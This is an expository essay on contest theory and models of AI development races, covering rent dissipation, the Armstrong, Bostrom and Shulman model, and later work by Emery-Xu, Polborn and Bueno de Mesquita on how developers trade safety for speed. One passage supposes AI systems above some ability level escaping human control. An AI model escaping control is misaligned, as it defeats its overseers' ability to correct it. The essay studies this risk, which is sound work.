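Real contestants don't all respond alike either. Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti, in *Performance responses to competition across skill levels in rank-order tournaments*, studied 2,775 contestants whom the organisers had assigned at random to 755 software contests. Most did worse when they faced more rivals, but the most skilled did better. A sponsor who needs one outstanding result may therefore want more contestants than the average response suggests. Ozdenoren and Erkurt reach a similar conclusion for research under time pressure in which a few ideas are vastly better than the rest, and give the parallel funding of COVID-19 vaccines as an example.

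### When the prize grows with the work

In a race for a market, the winner's earnings may depend on its own work. *Innovation Contests* cites earlier work by Kaplan and others on all-pay auctions in which the reward depends on effort. Suppose the winner of an all-pay auction earns 100 plus half a unit for every unit of its own effort. A firm with no rival would make no effort, since each unit costs 1 and returns a half. Two rivals would randomise between 0 and 200, compared with 0 and 100 for a fixed prize of 100. Each spends 77 on average, up from 50. Together they spend about 155, which is also the average prize. They still use up the original 100, but their effort adds about 55 to the prize.

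Competition can also make firms stop developing an innovation too early. *Patent Rights and Innovation Disclosure* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2016) models a race in which a firm that has made a secret breakthrough can keep improving it, and ends the race when it files a patent. Waiting makes the innovation more valuable but risks letting a rival file first, which can lead firms to file too early. Other forces push them to wait too long, such as their disregard for the money rivals spend while the race continues.

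To see which is stronger, Hopenhayn and Squintani fitted a version of the model with an endless series of races to American seed breeding in the late 1980s. They estimated that the best research time was 43 percent longer than the actual one, and that patented innovations had 62 percent of the value they should have had. The data did not show how fast a seed improves with further work, so they chose rates of improvement that matched observed research times and rates of return. The estimates are therefore rough, but they concern hurried products, which are closer to what people fear from AI developers than overspending is.

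### When losers can copy the winner

In a winner-take-all race, one firm's progress harms the other. If the loser can copy the discovery, the same progress helps it. Doraszelski (2008), in *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races*, compares the two cases for a pair of firms that can change their spending as they go. The prize for the winner is 0.23 in both. His effort levels translate into these average waits for a discovery:

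| What the loser gets | Wait when firms compete | Wait that is best for both firms |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.0 years | 5.9 years |
| As much as the winner | 6.9 years | 3.9 years |

With no copying, the firms go almost twice as fast as they would choose together. With free copying, each hopes that the other will pay for the discovery, and they go too slowly. Doraszelski proves that firms overinvest exactly when the loser's payoff is lower than the value of still being in the race. In this example, his formulas imply that the switch to underinvestment comes when the loser's payoff is about 52 percent of the winner's, so copying that leaves the loser with less than that reduces overinvestment without ending it. The speed that is best for the firms may not be best for everyone else. He cites case studies of 17 innovations in which the median return to society was 56 percent and the median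 return to the firm was 25 percent.

Which losers are paid also matters. Ozdenoren and Erkurt found that when identical rivals can search without limit, their total spending depends only on the total prize money and the last-placed rival's prize. Three bakeries competing for $10,000 spend an average of $10,000 in total, whether the first takes everything or the top two get $5,000 each. If the prizes are $5,000, $3,000 and $2,000, they spend an average of only $4,000 in total. A market with room for two profitable companies therefore does little to reduce spending in a race among three if the third still gets nothing.

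A competitor that is behind may also be able to shrink the prize. *Publish or Perish*, a law review article, argues that it can publish its findings to stop a rival from getting the patent, and criticizes patent theorists for expecting the loser to simply drop out.

### When there is no finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an article on the national security site Lawfare, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that AI development is not a race between the United States and China. The space race ended with a landing on the Moon, but they see no comparable endpoint in AI, where military and commercial capabilities keep accumulating. They also do not expect a lead to last. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The company said little about its methods, but rivals learned from the release that the approach worked, and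 four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1. Customers can also switch between models easily. They think a country could win for good only by conquering or permanently disabling its rival.

Arbel and Tokson accept that some technological leads have lasted for decades, as in stealth aircraft and the most advanced chip-making machines. But those leads depend on factories and manufacturing know-how, whereas AI methods spread through papers, products and departing staff. The best argument for a lasting lead in AI is that a system could improve itself, so that a small advantage would compound. Arbel and Tokson doubt that it would, because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity, and they think a rival would catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves.

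A contest needs only a gap between the payoffs to leading and lagging, and even a temporary gap can be worth competing for. Suppose the leader earns 10 a year more than the laggard. At a discount rate of 5 percent, a permanent lead is worth 200, while a four-month lead is worth about 3.3. Under the ratio form, the shorter lead reduces spending on a single contest by 98 percent. But if rivals can win a new lead every four months, they compete for 3.3 three times a year, and the whole series is again worth about 200. If breakthroughs come only every two years and the laggard catches up after four months, somebody leads for a sixth of the time, and the total at stake falls to about a sixth.

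The lack of a finish line is thus a weaker objection than the leaking of knowledge, which can keep anyone from staying ahead for long. Arbel and Tokson themselves call an American lead "worth having" and accept that new weapons can bring a temporary advantage in battle, which could matter a great deal if war broke out then. They object to treating such benefits as a reason to skip the usual weighing of costs. They also warn that belief in a race can create one. Contest theory supports this warning, since effort depends on the prize rivals expect, even if they are wrong about it.

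How much the leader loses by pausing for safety testing depends on how the laggard catches up. If the laggard learns mainly from the leader's release, as with o1, a leader that spends four extra months on testing can keep its four-month lead and loses mainly the income from those months. If the laggard is about to make the same discovery by itself, the leader can lose its whole lead during those four months.

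## The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

In the contests described so far, rivals choose how much to spend. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead had them choose how much safety to give up. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University first published the model as a short technical report, and a journal published it in 2016. Much of the later theory of AI races is an extension or critique of it.

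In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely. It picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds.

A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. If the winner has safety s, its expected payoff is s and each loser's is (1 − e)s. Beating an equally careful rival rather than losing to it is therefore worth es. Each team weighs this gain against the extra risk of disaster from lowering its own safety.

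Enmity is a ratio that compares how bad a rival's win would be with how bad a disaster would be. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use the model to study a pledge to donate huge profits. They explain that at e = 0.4 a firm regards another firm's win as 40 percent as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be low because second place is comfortable or because a disaster would be terrible. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) give a safe win a payoff of 1, a safe loss 1 − W and a catastrophe −C, which is an enmity of W / (1 + C) on the 2013 scale. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (C = 9), enmity is only 0.1. Roussel and colleagues present values of C above 1 as a departure from the 2013 model, but that model already covers them through low enmity. It excludes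 only enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The other important number is µ, which measures how much teams can differ in capability compared with what they can gain by cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. When µ is 0.2, teams' capabilities differ by at most 0.2, so a modest cut in safety can erase any lead. When µ is 5, two teams differ by 1.67 on average, and the weaker one usually cannot win even by abandoning safety.

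### When nobody knows any team's capability

In one case of the model, teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would succeed. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) treat this case as a lower bound on what competitors know.

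Since nothing distinguishes the teams, they all choose the same s and each wins with probability 1/n. Now let one team cut its safety by a small amount ε. It overtakes its best rival if that rival was ahead by less than ε, which happens with probability ε/µ however many rivals there are. Winning is worth es more than losing, so the cut brings an expected gain of ε · es/µ. It also makes a disaster more likely by ε if the team wins, which costs ε/n on average. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, so

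s = µ / (en)

If µ is at least en, no team gains by cutting corners, even starting from complete safety, so every team takes full precautions and the risk of disaster is zero. If µ is smaller, the risk is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, the formula gives s = 1. A team that cut its safety by one percentage point would raise its chance of winning by half a percentage point, which would add 0.005 to its expected payoff. It would also add a percentage point of risk in the half of cases where it wins, which would subtract the same amount. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, s is again 1, because the team gains half as much from winning, and this offsets the doubled effect of a safety cut on its chance of winning.

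### When each team knows only its own capability

A team that knows its capability can choose its safety level accordingly. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium in which every team sets its safety by the same rule s(c) and a more capable team always has a higher score. The most capable team then wins, so a team with capability c wins with probability (c/µ)ⁿ⁻¹, the chance that all the others are less capable.

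A small cut in safety again lets a team overtake rivals slightly ahead of it. How many it overtakes depends on their own choices. If stronger teams put part of their extra capability into safety, their scores are closer together, and the same cut gets past more of them. With s′ for the rate at which safety rises with capability, a cut of ε beats rivals whose capability is higher by up to ε / (1 − s′). Multiplying the extra chance of winning by es, setting the result equal to the extra risk and cancelling the common terms gives

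e · s · (n − 1) = c · (1 − s′)

The solution is a straight line, s = c / c\*, where

c\* = e(n − 1) + 1

Teams with a capability of c\* or more take full precautions. Weaker teams take fewer, and the weakest take almost none, because they win so rarely that the extra risk barely lowers their expected payoff.

To get the overall risk, Armstrong and colleagues average 1 − s over the possible capabilities of the winner:

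- if µ is below c\*, the risk is 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)c\*);
- if µ is c\* or more, the risk is (c\*/µ)ⁿ / (n + 1).

For two teams with an enmity of 1 and µ = 2, c\* is 2, so each team's safety is half its capability. The winner's capability is the higher of two random values between 0 and 2, which averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the risk is 1/3. With an enmity of 0.5 and µ = 1, c\* is 1.5 and the winner's capability averages 2/3. Dividing by 1.5 gives an average safety of 0.44 and a risk of about 0.56.

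### When everyone knows every capability

If all capabilities are public, only the capability gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and Δ is 0.2. If the leader chose complete safety, the laggard could win with a safety just under 0.8. Its expected payoff would be nearly 0.8, against 0.5 for letting the leader win, so it would cut safety. The leader must therefore cut safety too. If the leader's safety is 0.4, the laggard can win only with a safety below 0.2, for an expected payoff below 0.2. Losing gives it half of 0.4, or 0.2, so it no longer gains by overtaking.

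In general, the laggard can win with a safety of just under s − Δ and gets (1 − e)s by losing. It stops trying when these are equal, which makes the leader's safety

s = Δ / e

or 1 if the gap is at least e. The leader always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add the laggard's choice, which is 1 − e times the leader's safety. In the example that is 0.2, just low enough that the leader would lose if it took any more care.

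Both teams would be better off if the laggard could bind itself not to challenge. The leader would choose complete safety and get 1 instead of 0.4, and the laggard would get 0.5 instead of 0.2. But a nonbinding promise would not be enough, because once the leader chooses complete safety, the laggard can overtake it and get nearly 0.8.

Averaging 1 − s over all possible gaps gives a risk of

1 − µ / (e(n + 1))

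when µ is below e. When µ is e or more, some leads are big enough for complete safety, and the risk has an extra term:

1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ / (e(n + 1)µⁿ)

For two teams with enmity e = 1 and µ = 2, this is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 5/12. The result is the same with e = 0.5 and µ = 1, since the formula depends only on the ratio of µ to e. In both cases the leader is far enough ahead to be completely safe a quarter of the time.

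### Whether knowing more makes the race more dangerous

The risks for two teams are:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 56% | 42% |
| close to 0 | 1 | 0 | 33% | close to 0 |

Complete ignorance is the safest setting throughout the table, but openness is safer than private knowledge in the two lower rows. These results only partly support the claim in Armstrong and colleagues' abstract that the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Later in the paper, they acknowledge that openness can be safer when µ and enmity are low.

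Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the risk under openness to close rivals, and the risk under private knowledge to winners with low capability. Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2, with an enmity of 1 and µ = 2. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team chooses a safety of 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent. If both know that the gap is only 0.4, the stronger team lowers its safety to 0.4 and the risk rises to 60 percent. But if the weaker team's capability is 0.4, the stronger team chooses complete safety under openness, while under private knowledge it still runs a 20 percent risk because it doesn't know its rival is so far behind.

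At an enmity of 1, these effects are easiest to compare by treating the race as a sealed-bid auction. A team's capability is what the item is worth to it, its score is its bid, and its remaining safety is its profit if it wins. Because only the winner pays, unlike in an all-pay auction, the teams don't need to randomise. Before the upper limit on safety is applied, the winner's profit averages µ/3 for two teams, whether or not they know each other's capabilities, which is why the risks are equal at µ = 1. At µ = 2 the profit averages 2/3 in both settings, but it varies more under openness, from near 0 when the teams are close to near 2 when one is far ahead. Safety cannot exceed 1, so profit above that level can't make up for the low safety in close races, and the winner's average safety under openness falls to 7/12.

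Lower enmity strengthens the case for openness. When teams know each other's capabilities, a laggard with little enmity is content to lose, so the leader can be careful. When capabilities are private, some danger remains even if enmity is very low, because a very weak team still takes almost no precautions. Its score is close to zero, and a stronger team must score higher to win. No team's safety can then exceed its capability, so when µ is 1 the risk stays above a third however small enmity becomes. (At an enmity of exactly zero, the teams could all choose complete safety.) Reducing enmity always helps in this model, as Armstrong and colleagues found, but it helps least when teams keep their capabilities secret.

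A higher µ makes private knowledge safer relative to openness. Under private knowledge, the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µⁿ, where n is the number of teams. Under openness, the top two teams need only be close in capability, and the probability of that falls in proportion to 1/µ. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5, the two settings are equally risky when µ is 5/3. When µ is 5, the risk is 3 percent under private knowledge and 10 percent under openness.

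### What another team adds

The next table keeps enmity at 0.5 and compares two teams with five.

| µ | Teams | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.3% | 22% |

When nobody knows any capabilities, a cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount with two teams as with five. But a team in a field of five wins only a fifth of the time, so it bears the added risk from its own cut less often. It therefore cuts safety more, unless µ is high enough for every team to choose complete safety. Under openness, more teams make the race closer, because the average gap between the top two teams' capabilities is µ / (n + 1). At µ = 5, that gap is 1.67 for two teams and 0.83 for five.

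Only under private knowledge can adding teams lower the risk. More teams make a team of any given capability less careful, but they also make the winner more capable, since the winner is the best of more random draws. At µ = 5, teams take full precautions from a capability of 1.5 if there are two of them and from 3 if there are five. The chance that the winner falls below this threshold is similar, at 9 percent for two teams and 8 percent for five. But a winner below the threshold usually takes more precautions when there are five teams, so the average risk in those cases is one in six instead of one in three. According to the model's formulas, five teams are safer than two when µ is above about 3.8.

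This is a weak argument for having more competitors. It applies only where the risk is already small, and it depends on teams not knowing each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. They think splitting a team would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams somehow forgot what they knew about each other's capabilities.

### The assumptions that carry the results

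The journal version of *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) adds a last sentence to the abstract that makes the model's usefulness conditional on its results persisting in more realistic models.

The team with the highest score always wins, which in contest theory makes the contest maximally decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues call this a strong assumption. It leads two equally capable teams who know they are equal to take no precautions, because if both kept the same level of safety, either could win outright by slightly reducing its own. The ranking of openness and private knowledge is especially sensitive to this assumption and can reverse in models where luck plays a larger role.

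Armstrong and colleagues assume, in a footnote, that only the winner can cause a disaster. A laggard can therefore be reckless without harming itself or anyone else. Under openness and at an enmity of 1, the laggard drops every precaution, but this adds no danger in the model because the laggard's AI never runs. Roussel and colleagues make the same assumption but list it among their model's limits, since a state that lost the race might go on to build its own system. In Gan's model, by contrast, a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys what all of them stand to gain.

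In the model, safety always reduces performance, at the same rate for every team and every precaution. Halving that rate would have the same effect as doubling µ. For two teams with an enmity of 1, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk from 50 percent to zero when neither team knows either team's capability, and from 67 to 42 percent under openness. Armstrong and colleagues thought people could do little to change µ except steer research toward approaches that reward risk-taking less. Work that makes precautions reduce performance less would also raise µ.

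Finally, each team chooses only once, so Fudenberg and Koh class the model as a static game. Armstrong and colleagues describe teams cutting safety little by little in response to one another until none gains by going further, but their equations contain only the end point. In the model, no team can see a rival cut corners and respond, slow down after building a lead, or become more careful as its system starts to look dangerous. The laggard that would gain by standing aside also cannot show the leader, step by step, that it is doing so.

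## Why later models disagree about rivals and secrecy

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, and only the winner can cause a disaster. Three later models change these assumptions and reach conflicting conclusions, though each rival still chooses only once. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when a small lead is very likely to decide the race. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that a third rival can make a race safer, but Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that dividing an industry among more firms makes it more dangerous.

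### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues study two states racing to build a dangerous military technology. They keep the 2013 payoffs, but the winner depends on luck as well as performance. Each state's chance of winning follows the difference form, with performance (capability minus safety) in place of effort and k as the decisiveness. A state that leads by 0.5 in performance wins 73 percent of the time when k is 2, 88 percent when k is 4, and almost always when k is 20.

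Luck makes the most difference between equals who know they are equal. In the 2013 model, they drop every precaution. Here, cutting safety by a small amount ε from a tie raises a state's chance of winning by εk/4, and winning is worth es more than losing. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the half of cases where the state wins. The gain, es · εk/4, equals the cost, ε/2, when

s = 2 / (ke)

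If this is more than 1, both states take full precautions. With an enmity of 1, safety is 1 when k is 2, 0.5 when k is 4, and 0.1 when k is 20.

Luck lowers the risk in some races but raises it in lopsided ones. The open race between capabilities of 1.6 and 1.2 at an enmity of 1 has a 60 percent risk without luck. When k is 4, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.67 and the risk falls to 43 percent. If the weaker state's capability is only 0.4, the race has no risk without luck. When k is 4, the leader still takes full precautions, but the laggard wins one time in eight with a safety of 0.29, so the risk is 9 percent.

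More decisive races are usually more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues prove this for states that know nobody's capability or only their own, except where the risk is already zero. Under openness, they prove only that a perfectly decisive race is riskier than one decided almost entirely by chance. In their simulations, the risk under openness rises steeply with k but falls slightly once k passes 20.

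They illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from 1 pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much surer that a bomb was feasible, and by 1944 the Manhattan Project was costing 0.4 percent of American GDP. The timing fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war between 1940 and 1942, which raised the stakes of losing.

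### Whether openness makes the race safer

Emery-Xu and colleagues also revise the 2013 comparison between openness and private knowledge. With an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities spread between 0 and 1.44, they report that openness is more dangerous than private knowledge when k is above 6, and safer when k is below 6. (At these values, the 2013 formulas give a risk of 49 percent in both settings, so without luck there is nothing to choose between them.)

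Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that luck reduces the danger from close races more than the danger from weak states. The first is the main danger when knowledge is open, and the second when it is private. In their account, a small cut in safety during a close race raises a state's chance of winning by less when luck plays a larger part, so both states quickly become more careful. A little luck hardly changes a weak state's chances, so its safety improves more slowly.

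The part about close races agrees with the formula for equals. But the comparison also depends on the article's formula for private knowledge, which cannot be exact. If µ is close to zero, all states have nearly the same capability, so it makes no difference who knows what, and safety should be 2/(ke) in every setting. The article's results for complete ignorance and for openness match this value, but at an enmity of 1 its formula for private knowledge gives 1.39/k instead of 2/k.

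The formula is wrong because it calculates a state's chance of winning from capabilities, while the model's rule uses performance. This made no difference in the 2013 model, where the most capable team also had the highest performance and always won. When luck plays a part, the chance of winning also depends on the size of the gap between states, and states are closer in performance than in capability because stronger states take more care. The formula therefore underestimates a weak state's chance of winning, and so overestimates how reckless the state will be.

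When k is 4 and the article's other values are kept, solving numerically for the states' best choices gives a risk of about 24 percent under private knowledge and 31 percent under openness. This reverses the published ranking for a race of moderate decisiveness. One case doesn't settle the ranking for other values of enmity and µ, but the claim that openness is safer in less decisive races needs a new calculation before anyone relies on it.

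The article also gives historical examples. In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961, the United States had learned that it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Secrecy was dangerous in this case because the United States did not know it was ahead. The article's example of dangerous openness is the launch of the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, which showed the United States that its rival was only slightly ahead. An American satellite followed within four months. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

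These cases are better evidence about effort than about safety, because a state that builds more missiles has not necessarily taken fewer precautions with each one. The cases were also chosen to illustrate the model, so they cannot test it.

Other kinds of openness can have different effects. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms that can react to each other over time have more trouble sustaining mutual restraint when capabilities are hidden. In Gan's model, laboratories publish their findings immediately, so they all work from the same frontier. None can get ahead, and they slow to the pace they would choose together. Sharing all findings removes the reason to hurry that a laboratory has when it knows a rival is close behind. Real publication falls short of this ideal because it comes late and leaves things out.

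### When the loser's carelessness counts

A state can cause an accident in a test long before anyone wins the race, so Emery-Xu and colleagues let the risk of disaster depend on both states' safety. The loser's share of responsibility is λ, between 0 and 1/2, and the chance of avoiding disaster is (1 − λ) times the winner's safety plus λ times the loser's.

When nobody knows any state's capability, this multiplies the earlier safety level by 1 − eλ, before the cap at 1. With an enmity of 1, µ = 2 and no luck, both states take full precautions if only the winner's safety counts. If both states' safety counts equally, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster rises from zero to 50 percent.

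Safety falls because a state cares less about the consequences of its own carelessness if it loses the race. A disaster destroys the full value of its success if it wins, but only the rival's success if it loses. It values the rival's success at 1 − e, which is zero when enmity e is 1. When λ is larger, more of the damage from a state's carelessness occurs when it has lost, so it has less reason to be careful.

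When states know at least their own capabilities, the loser also tends to be weaker and therefore less careful, so giving its choices more weight directly increases the risk. In the article's simulations, the risk rises with the loser's share in all three information settings.

The two shares always add up to one, so the model divides a single risk between the states. The danger would be greater if each state could independently cause a disaster. Two states with a safety of 0.5 each would then avoid disaster only a quarter of the time, rather than half the time as in this model.

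### When the most reckless developer sets the risk

In Polborn's model, each of n developers decides how tightly to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it stronger, but beyond some threshold it causes a catastrophe for everyone. The threshold is the same for all developers, and nobody knows where it is. Polborn compares this to the wartime fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A bomb powerful enough to do that would have done it no matter who built it. The chance of catastrophe therefore depends only on the loosest restrictions any developer chooses.

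If there is no catastrophe, the developers compete under the ratio form with decisiveness r. Winning is worth V, losing is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −1, so V is the size of the prize relative to the loss from a catastrophe. In the simplest version, a technology's strength is proportional to its risk, so a developer with safety s has strength 1 − s.

Suppose one developer has a safety level of 0.8 and its only rival has 0.9. The less safe technology exposes both to a 20 percent risk. If the more careful developer relaxes to 0.8, the risk stays at 20 percent and, when r is 1, its chance of winning rises from one third to one half, so it relaxes. The same reasoning applies to any developer more careful than the least careful one, so in any pure-strategy equilibrium all developers choose the same safety level.

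That level depends only on the developer that values the prize most, because it has the strongest reason to go further. More cautious developers may regret the result, but they still match it. The response is weaker in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, where the least careful rival does not determine the whole risk. A state facing a rival less concerned about disaster takes less care than it would against a rival like itself.

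To find a level that can last, suppose all the developers have safety s and the most reckless considers making its technology 1 percent stronger. Its chance of winning rises by r(n − 1)/n² percentage points, which is worth something only if there is no catastrophe. The risk of catastrophe rises by 1 percent of its current level, 1 − s. A catastrophe would cost the developer 1 and also its expected prize of V/n. The change does not pay if

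s · rV(n − 1)/n² ≤ (1 − s)(1 + V/n)

In the safest equilibrium the two sides are equal, which gives

(1 − s)/s = rV(n − 1) / (n² + nV)

The right-hand side grows in proportion to r, because a more decisive contest rewards extra strength more, while the loss from a catastrophe stays the same. With two developers and a prize worth only a tenth of that loss, the risk is 2.3 percent when r is 1, 6.7 percent when r is 3, and 42 percent when r is 30. If an unrestricted technology carried a 40 percent risk, developers would abandon all restraint once r reached 28.

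Abandoning all restraint is always an equilibrium in this model, even at a low r. If everyone else has done so, a careful developer only lowers its chance of winning. Polborn focuses on the safest equilibrium and notes that developers can avoid the worse ones if they move in turn and see what the others have chosen.

### Why a third rival can make the others more careful

For r = 1, the right-hand side of the formula is V/(4 + 2V) with two developers, 2V/(9 + 3V) with three, and 9V/(100 + 10V) with ten. The table gives the resulting risk of catastrophe.

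| Prize V, compared with a catastrophe loss of 1 | Two developers | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 8.7% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 21.1% | 13.0% |
| 10 | 29.4% | 33.9% | 31.0% |

A single developer would take no risk, since it wins anyway. Two developers are more dangerous than three if V is below 1 and less dangerous if V is above 1. Ten developers are more dangerous than two if V is above 8.

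Adding developers has two opposing effects. In a larger field, a slightly stronger technology is less likely to change who wins, so each developer is more careful. But each also expects a smaller share of the prize, so it has less to lose in a catastrophe and is less careful. When the prize is small, the second effect hardly matters because most of the loss is the catastrophe itself, which, as Polborn points out, is just as bad for a developer however many others die.

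Polborn regards a V below 1 as a mild assumption. A developer with a V of 1 would be indifferent between losing the race without a catastrophe and a coin toss between winning and catastrophe, and most people would refuse that bet if catastrophe meant extinction. But he suggests that the catastrophe could also stand for something less extreme, such as the rapid loss of most traditional jobs. A company might lose much less from that than it would gain by winning, which would put V above 1.

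V converts to an enmity of V/(1 + V), so a V of 1 is an enmity of 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues use an enmity of 0.9 in their main example, which corresponds to a V of 9. At that value, two developers are safer than either three or ten in Polborn's model. Someone who worries about races because rivals hate to lose therefore cannot take comfort from Polborn's result about extra rivals.

His formula needs one correction in larger fields. It rules out small increases in strength but not large ones, the same kind of oversight that misled users of the ratio form in rent-seeking. Polborn's own example includes ten developers with V = 0.1 and r = 3, for which the formula gives a risk of 2.6 percent. A developer that raised the risk to 6 percent would win 58 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and would be better off. The lowest risk at which nobody gains from such a jump is about 3.4 percent.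 That is still about half the risk with two developers, so the comparison survives. (When r is 1, as in the table, large increases don't pay either.)

### Whose accident it is

With a common threshold, ten equally lax developers are no more dangerous than one. That makes sense if the danger depends on an unknown fact about the technology, such as whether systems above a certain level of ability escape human control. It makes less sense for leaks, thefts and mistakes, which can happen separately at each laboratory.

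Suppose instead that each developer's technology could cause a catastrophe independently of the others. In Polborn's formula, each developer would choose the same level of risk as before, because taking slightly more risk would still harm it by the same amount. With V = 0.5 and r = 1, adding developers would make each one more careful but raise the total risk. Each developer would run a 9.1 percent risk in a field of two and a 4.1 percent risk in a field of ten, while the total risk would rise from 17 percent with two developers to 24 percent with three and 34 percent with ten.

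Gan reaches a similar conclusion for laboratories that choose how much of their computing power to spend on research. If each laboratory has its own fixed hazard, adding laboratories can lead each to do less research, but the total risk still rises in the calibrated cases. If the hazard is fixed for the whole industry, so that each laboratory's share shrinks as more join, adding laboratories makes each one race harder.

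A third possibility is that only the winner can cause a disaster, as in the 2013 model and the basic version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model. They study two states, but their formula for known equals is easy to extend to n:

s = n / (ke(n − 1))

With an enmity of 1 and k = 4, safety falls from 0.5 with two rivals to 0.375 with three and 0.28 with ten. As in the 2013 model, a rival in a larger field wins less often and so bears less of the risk from its own carelessness. This outweighs the effect that Polborn found, so every rival takes less care.

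### When firms split a fixed pool of resources

The later paper by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues is about firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first, while safety slows it down but lowers the risk of catastrophe that all the firms share.

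Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic when it does. This happens because, under the raffle rule, a firm's chance of arriving first is its share of the industry's spending on speed. Suppose that spending totals 100 units. A single firm gains no advantage by moving a unit from safety to speed, because it is certain to be first. One of two equal firms would raise its chance of being first by about half a percentage point, and one of ten equal firms by about 0.9 points. The smaller firm gains more because its rivals account for a larger share of the spending.

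In Polborn's earlier model, a new developer brings its own resources and a technology as strong as everyone else's. The total strength in the contest grows, so a small improvement by one developer counts for less. The other paper addresses a different question, in which an industry splits into smaller firms that divide a fixed pool. Each firm is smaller but the total stays the same, so an extra unit of speed counts for more.

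A new AI company could both add resources to the race and take some from its rivals. A company that raises new money and builds new data centres resembles Polborn's newcomer. One that hires researchers and buys scarce chips that would otherwise have gone to existing laboratories comes closer to dividing the pool. Researchers could try to measure what share of a newcomer's resources comes from its rivals.

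### Racing toward an expected loss

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size above which firms expect to lose from AGI but race anyway. They expect to lose because each firm's chance of winning the prize is too small to make up for the risk of catastrophe. In smaller markets, firms expect to gain.

Suppose winning the prize is as good as a catastrophe is bad, so the prize is worth 1 and a catastrophe −1, and AGI carries a 20 percent risk of catastrophe. Each of n equal firms then expects 0.8/n − 0.2, which is a gain of 0.2 with two firms, nothing with four, and a loss of 0.04 with five. If one of the five drops out and the others carry on at the same level of risk, it gives up its chance of the prize but still faces the catastrophe, so its expected loss grows to 0.2. It does better to stay in the race, even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI. In the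 paper's model, the risk also rises as the industry splits into more firms, so it takes fewer firms for the expected gain to disappear.

Dziuda gave the same explanation in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's school of public policy. She said the catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part in the race, so they may as well try to win. Bueno de Mesquita added that this could explain why companies call for rules binding all of them while they continue to race. That is plausible, but companies could also want regulation for other reasons, such as keeping out competitors. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which models the timing of investment, also finds conditions under which firms race despite an expected loss, and calls these conditions a "suicide region."

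The critical size also determines how giving every firm more resources affects the risk of catastrophe. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms, because each can spend more on safety as well as on speed. Above the critical size, they make AGI more dangerous. AGI arrives sooner in both cases.

Impatience may be part of the reason. A firm that expects to gain from AGI wants both to be first and to have AGI soon. When all firms are rich, AGI will come soon anyway, so the firm has less reason to hurry and can take more care. A firm that expects to lose from AGI would like to delay it, so it spends less on speed. When all firms are rich, it can do little to delay AGI, so only the motive to be first remains.

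### How the models answer the two questions

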